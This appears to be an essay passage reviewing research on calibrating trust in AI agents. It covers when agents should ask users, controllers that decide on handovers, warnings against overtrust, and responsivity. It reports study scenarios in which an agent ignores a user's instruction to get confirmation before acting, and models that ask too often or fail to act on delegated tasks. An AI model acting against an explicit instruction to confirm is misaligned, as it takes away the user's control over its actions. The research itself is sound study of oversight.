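People can still calibrate their trust when reliability is uneven. Lee and See cite work from 2000 by Anthony Masalonis, in which training made air traffic controllers' trust in a decision aid more appropriate when the aid's reliability depended on the situation. *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) describes an experiment of this kind.

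In a simulation, air traffic controllers used an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned in a short training session that the tool would do worse in those scenarios. As Masalonis had predicted, the trained controllers trusted it less in free flight.

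The trained group's trust became more specific, but they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They were more likely to report conflicts whether or not the conflicts were real, which suggests that they had become more willing to raise an alarm but no better at spotting danger.

They were also more likely in general to accept the tool's judgments without question. This was usually the right thing to do, but it suggests that users who receive a list of an agent's weaknesses may assume that everything not on the list is safe.

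The controllers had to learn about one weakness, in one kind of traffic. A general-purpose agent may have hundreds of weaknesses, and its user may not recognise when they matter. She would therefore need the equivalent of Masalonis's training when she makes a request. Software could match the request to earlier ones and show her, for example, that the agent succeeded on 18 of the last 40 similar requests. Even allowing for chance, its true success rate on such requests would probably be between 30% and 60%, well below her threshold.

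Lee and See recommend that a system help people classify situations by what the automation can do in them. They also describe an experiment that varied the brightness of information sources on a display according to their reliability. People gave more weight to the more reliable sources without having to remember which ones they were.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest studying whether reliability estimates based on their consistency and predictability metrics would calibrate users' trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence. In their results, those statements often fail to separate successes from failures, which gives some reason to test other estimates.

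The success rates that software shows users would have to come from checked results. If the software counted every run without a complaint as a success, and users noticed only one failure in five, it would report 89% for B. An organisation could avoid this by having someone check a random sample of runs. After a model update, it could rerun a fixed set of old tasks, several times each because single runs vary so much.

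Epoch already does something similar on a small scale. It grades agents on Epoch's own work by the standards it sets for its staff. It has partly automated basic charts, where Fable 5.1 usually meets those standards. For other work, it expects people to check and correct what agents produce.

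## Choosing when to involve the user as work proceeds

If an agent's reliability differs from task to task, a fixed amount of user involvement will be too much for some tasks and too little for others. An agent could vary how much it involves the user as it works, for example by booking a simple return flight alone but asking about a trip with four stops. To do this well, it needs to know which decisions the user wants to make and when the user's involvement would improve the result.

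### More or less independence than the user wanted

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that start useful work before anyone requests it, and distinguishes three levels of intervention. An agent can "prepare" material without showing it or changing anything, "suggest" an action for the user to review, or "execute" the action without further confirmation. The right level can vary within one project. A developer might let an agent edit test code freely but want to review any change to the application itself.

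Thirty students and professionals read four logs, each describing a simulated week with an agent. In one log, the user had told the agent to always get confirmation before adding language review sessions to a calendar. On day 2 the agent asked first. On day 4 it added a session without asking and reported it afterward. The agent's work was correct in every log, so only its independence varied. Participants imagined they were the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

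| Agent's behaviour at one rating and the next | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Followed the user's preference, then went against it | −1.86 |
| Went against it, then followed it | +1.27 |
| Followed it both times | +0.17 |
| Went against it both times | −0.44 |

When the agent went against the user's preference once and then returned to it, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end. Participants still rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

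Asking too often also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that had twice sought approval after being told not to. But people minded unauthorised actions more. Oh and colleagues asked participants to choose between an agent that gave the user the wrong level of control and one that gave the right level but left out a detail. Participants chose the agent that left out a detail 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve actions, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated the task.

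It isn't clear whether the loss of trust was miscalibrated. The agent had scheduled every session correctly, so participants had no reason to doubt its scheduling. However, an agent that ignores an instruction to ask first might also ignore a spending limit. A user whose trust has high functional specificity would trust the agent's scheduling as much as before but trust it less to stay within limits, and a single trust rating can't show this difference. Participants also read about someone else's week in under an hour and had nothing at stake.

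Agents often misjudge the level of involvement their users want. Oh and colleagues tested nine models with simulated users, and the best, Claude Opus 5, matched the preferred level only 52.4% of the time. When the user had delegated a task, the models made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases. Language models acting as judges still estimated users' trust in Claude Opus 5 at 4.25 out of 5. A designer who relied on such judges could miss a fault that sharply reduced people's trust in an agent.

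### What a forecast of failure leaves out

Even if the user has no fixed preference, the agent has to decide when to ask. A common approach is to estimate the chance that the agent will fail and call for help when that chance passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that an accurate forecast of failure doesn't show whether help would do any good. "Calibration" in their title refers to the accuracy of that forecast, not of a user's trust.

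They define the value of an intervention as the result it can be expected to produce, after costs. Its advantage is the difference between that value and the value of letting the agent continue:

advantage of intervening = value if someone intervenes − value if the agent continues

A forecast of failure describes only the second term. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, stopping scores 0, and handing the task to an expert deducts 0.05. The agent is equally likely to fail in these two invented situations.

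| | Expert can rescue the task | Task is almost beyond rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent fails if it continues | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the expert succeeds | 90% | 5% |
| Value of continuing | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Value of handing over | 0.75 | −0.95 |
| Best choice | Hand over | Stop |

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning objects. They replayed an agent's run to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over and stopping from there. This gave them the results of choices that an ordinary log would not contain. They used these results to train controllers, programs that choose among the three options.

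A controller's regret is how far its choices fell short of the best available ones. A controller trained to predict the agent's failure had an average regret of 0.513. Training a controller to predict the value of intervening instead, with the same information and the same kind of model, cut this to 0.094.

Better forecasts did not solve the problem. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%. In another test, a correction cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged. The correction changed the scores but kept the situations in the same order, so a threshold still couldn't separate those that needed different responses.

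The researchers then ran 300 new tasks in which the agent could hand over to GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

| When the agent handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |
| When the failure forecast triggered it | 48% | 37% |
| When a controller trained on the results of intervening chose it | 35% | 45% |

The last controller completed the most tasks and made fewer handovers than the failure forecast. Its average score was still only 0.020, because the scoring penalised a failure as heavily as it rewarded a success. Stopping at the first opportunity scored −0.010. The benefits were much smaller on two question-answering benchmarks, where intervening meant having the same model check its answer. On one, the improvement could have been due to chance.

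In all of these experiments, help came from a planning program, a list of correct actions, the same model or GPT-5.4, and never from a person. Software can give the same help on its fiftieth call as on its first, but a person may be tired or have stopped reading by then. Researchers also can't have a person repeat a decision as if for the first time. To estimate the value of asking people, they would probably have to randomize when an agent asks and compare the results across many users.

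### A rule for asking the user

For a user who approves or refuses single actions, a simple rule captures much of the same idea. The agent should ask when:

chance of failure × loss from a failure × chance that the user catches it > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of failing, and a failure would take the user 500 minutes to repair. If she catches 17% of failures when asked to approve the action, each request saves 0.02 × 500 × 0.17 = 1.7 minutes on average. If she catches 5%, it saves 0.5 minutes. (Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% late in them.) A one-minute check saves more time than it takes only if she catches more than 10% of failures, so it is worthwhile at 17% but not at 5%, although the chance of failure is the same in both cases.

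The rule treats every caught failure as preventing the whole loss, and it leaves out good actions that the user refuses by mistake. If she refuses 3% of good actions and each refusal wastes ten minutes, these mistakes waste an average of about 0.3 minutes per request. Asking a user who catches 5% of failures would then save almost no time, even if checking were nearly instant.

Asking often can make the user less likely to catch a failure. Imagine 100 actions, of which ten have an 11% chance of failing and 90 have a 1% chance, for an average of 2%. Suppose the user catches 5% of failures if the agent asks about every action, but 17% if it asks only ten times.

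| The agent asks about | Failures caught, on average | Minutes saved | Minutes spent checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 0.10 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Ten actions chosen at random | 0.03 | 17 | 10 | +7 |
| The ten riskiest actions | 0.19 | 94 | 10 | +84 |

When the agent asks only about the riskiest actions, the user catches nearly twice as many failures with a tenth of the requests. This requires the agent to know which actions are risky, and agents' own confidence is often a poor guide. The comparison also assumes that frequent requests cause the drop in attention, which the tester study doesn't establish.

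How much a question burdens the user also depends on when the agent asks it. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues accepted 26.7% of offers of correct help that would compete with their current work. They accepted 97.8% of offers of work done while they slept, even though they would have to correct it in the morning. When immediate help needed just ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, they still preferred to wait in 64.4% of comparisons. An agent could therefore save questions about a draft itinerary for a break, but it has to ask about a non-refundable payment before making it. Waiting can also let a mistake grow. One participant preferred the agent to work when they could check it, because they couldn't correct its mistakes while asleep.

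Some requests that fail the rule may still be worth making, because the rule counts only the failures that requests catch. A request can also give the user evidence about the agent, and an occasional turn at the work may restore her attention, as in the flight simulation. If she has explicitly asked to approve every payment, an agent that follows the rule instead also risks the loss of trust that Oh and colleagues measured.

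### Warning people who trust too much

An agent could also try to raise the user's chance of catching a failure by warning her when she seems to trust it too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an early test of this idea, using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road image or inspected it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. People were right more than 80% of the time in both.

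The software inferred overtrust from behaviour. It gave a warning if a participant chose automatic inspection in bad weather and had done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups got a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Okamura and Yamada analysed results from 116 people. In bad weather, those who got no warnings inspected 22% of the images themselves, which was not significantly more than in good weather, even though an on-screen indicator showed that the drone had become less reliable. The written message raised the share to 63% and was the only warning that produced significantly more manual inspection than no warning. People who saw it also became better at telling potholes from clear road. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% without warnings, but accuracy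 did not differ significantly across the five groups.

Okamura and Yamada did not measure trust separately, so participants may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter standard, under which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who switches to manual control whenever a message appears may not meet that standard.

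The software also had information that a real agent often lacks. The researchers had set the drone's reliability and designed the images so that people would do better in bad weather. With such information, an agent could simply hand over the tasks that its user would do better.

Later work has tried to make such cues more selective. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, constantly watching reliability information can add to people's workload. The paper describes Pred-RC, a method that shows confidence information only when it predicts that the information will usefully change whether a person relies on the machine.

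Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a chatbot. They planted plausible errors in its answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who let more errors through tended to copy and paste often, skip the instructions at the start and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them doubted an error and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the error, so a follow-up question is not a reliable sign that the user will reject a mistake. Liu and colleagues see these patterns as a step towards detecting overreliance as it happens, but they did not test a warning.

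In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a response to high and low trust, but they asked people about their trust instead of inferring it. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions and doctors each made 30 diagnoses, all with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

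When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its advice might be wrong, which cut people's acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. A compulsory ten-second pause also helped. When trust was below 5, an explanation supporting the advice made people less likely to reject correct advice. Giving either kind of explanation every time generally helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. This fits the idea that people stop paying attention to interventions that come too often.

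Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, but their estimates were not accurate enough. An agent that used their method would therefore have to keep asking the user how much she trusted it, adding interruptions. Their method also responds to high trust whether or not the AI is reliable enough to justify it. Their simulated AI was right only 71% or 64% of the time, so very high trust was usually too high. With an agent that was right 98% of the time, the same method would try to lower trust that might be well calibrated.

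The AI in these studies inspected images, answered questions or gave advice. None of the experiments tested warnings during a long task that an agent carried out for someone, where one unexamined step can affect everything after it.

### From calibrating trust to responding to goals

These warnings are all meant to correct the user's trust or reliance. Since the 2004 model, Lee has shifted the emphasis to the system. In 2023, he and Erin Chiou argued that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which automation responds to people and people can influence the automation. On this view, as automation becomes more capable, responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability and reliance.

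Suppose a traveller's flight is cancelled and she asks an agent to move her to the earliest one available, but then her meeting is called off. She may know exactly how often the agent finds the earliest flight, but this doesn't help if she no longer needs to travel. A responsive agent would notice the change in her calendar and ask whether she still wanted to go.

Chiou and Jessica Lee have since proposed five criteria for judging whether a machine is responsive. It should have the resources for its task and admit when it lacks them, anticipate the person's needs, make clear who is doing what, notice changes in its surroundings, and put shared goals first, even above the individual user's. They want systems to communicate their limits as problems arise, instead of leaving them to a terms-of-use document. They know of no instrument for measuring responsivity in such systems and are developing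 one.

Some evidence supports this change of emphasis. Oh and colleagues found that users trusted the agent less when it disregarded their wishes, even though its work was correct. He and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that calibrating trust was not enough to improve decisions made with AI. That finding is plausible, because a user can know how often an agent fails and still be unable to recognise or repair its failures.

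A defender of calibration can answer that responsivity is itself a capability, which agents will have to different degrees. If the agent notices only half of the relevant changes in the traveller's calendar, she needs to know this before she stops checking for them herself. An agent that asks thoughtful questions about her plans might also seem better at booking flights than it is, so she would need to calibrate her trust in both abilities.

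The fifth criterion strengthens this answer. An employer's agent that puts the company's travel budget above the traveller's convenience may be working as intended. But a traveller who believes it serves only her has misunderstood its purpose, one of the three bases of trust in the 2004 model. The more an agent weighs competing goals, the more its users need accurate information about whose goals come first.

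Calibrating trust is harder when an agent responds to its user, because its capability isn't fixed. An agent may do well for a user who corrects it and badly for one who doesn't, so its position on the horizontal axis of Lee and See's graph, which shows capability, depends partly on the user. A defender of calibration could measure how well the agent performs with a particular user under a particular arrangement, but would have to concede that its record with other people may be a poor guide.

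### How little researchers have tested

*User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviews research on how users can control language models in ways that bear on trust. Belosevic and a second reviewer screened 1,781 papers from 2022 to August 2025. Of the 773 that met their other criteria, they excluded 713 because these had left user studies for future work, leaving 60.

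Belosevic sorted these papers into seven approaches. The largest groups covered writing or creating things together with a model (13 papers) and explaining its output (12). Four papers covered tools for checking accuracy, and another four covered tools for protecting privacy. The experiment by He and colleagues on editing plans and supervising execution was an example of fitting a model into people's existing work.

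Belosevic counted a paper as being about trust if it dealt with something that makes a system trustworthy, such as accuracy, privacy or fairness, so a paper could be among the 60 without testing whether anyone's trust was calibrated to the system's capability. The review was not meant to be complete, and it left out preprints and models that handle images.

Belosevic found that the studies covered a limited range of situations and mostly assumed that users understood AI well. She recommends replacing on/off controls with graded ones that, for example, let users adjust how much initiative the system takes. She also calls for long studies of everyday use, which could show how users' trust in an agent and their checking of it affect each other over months.
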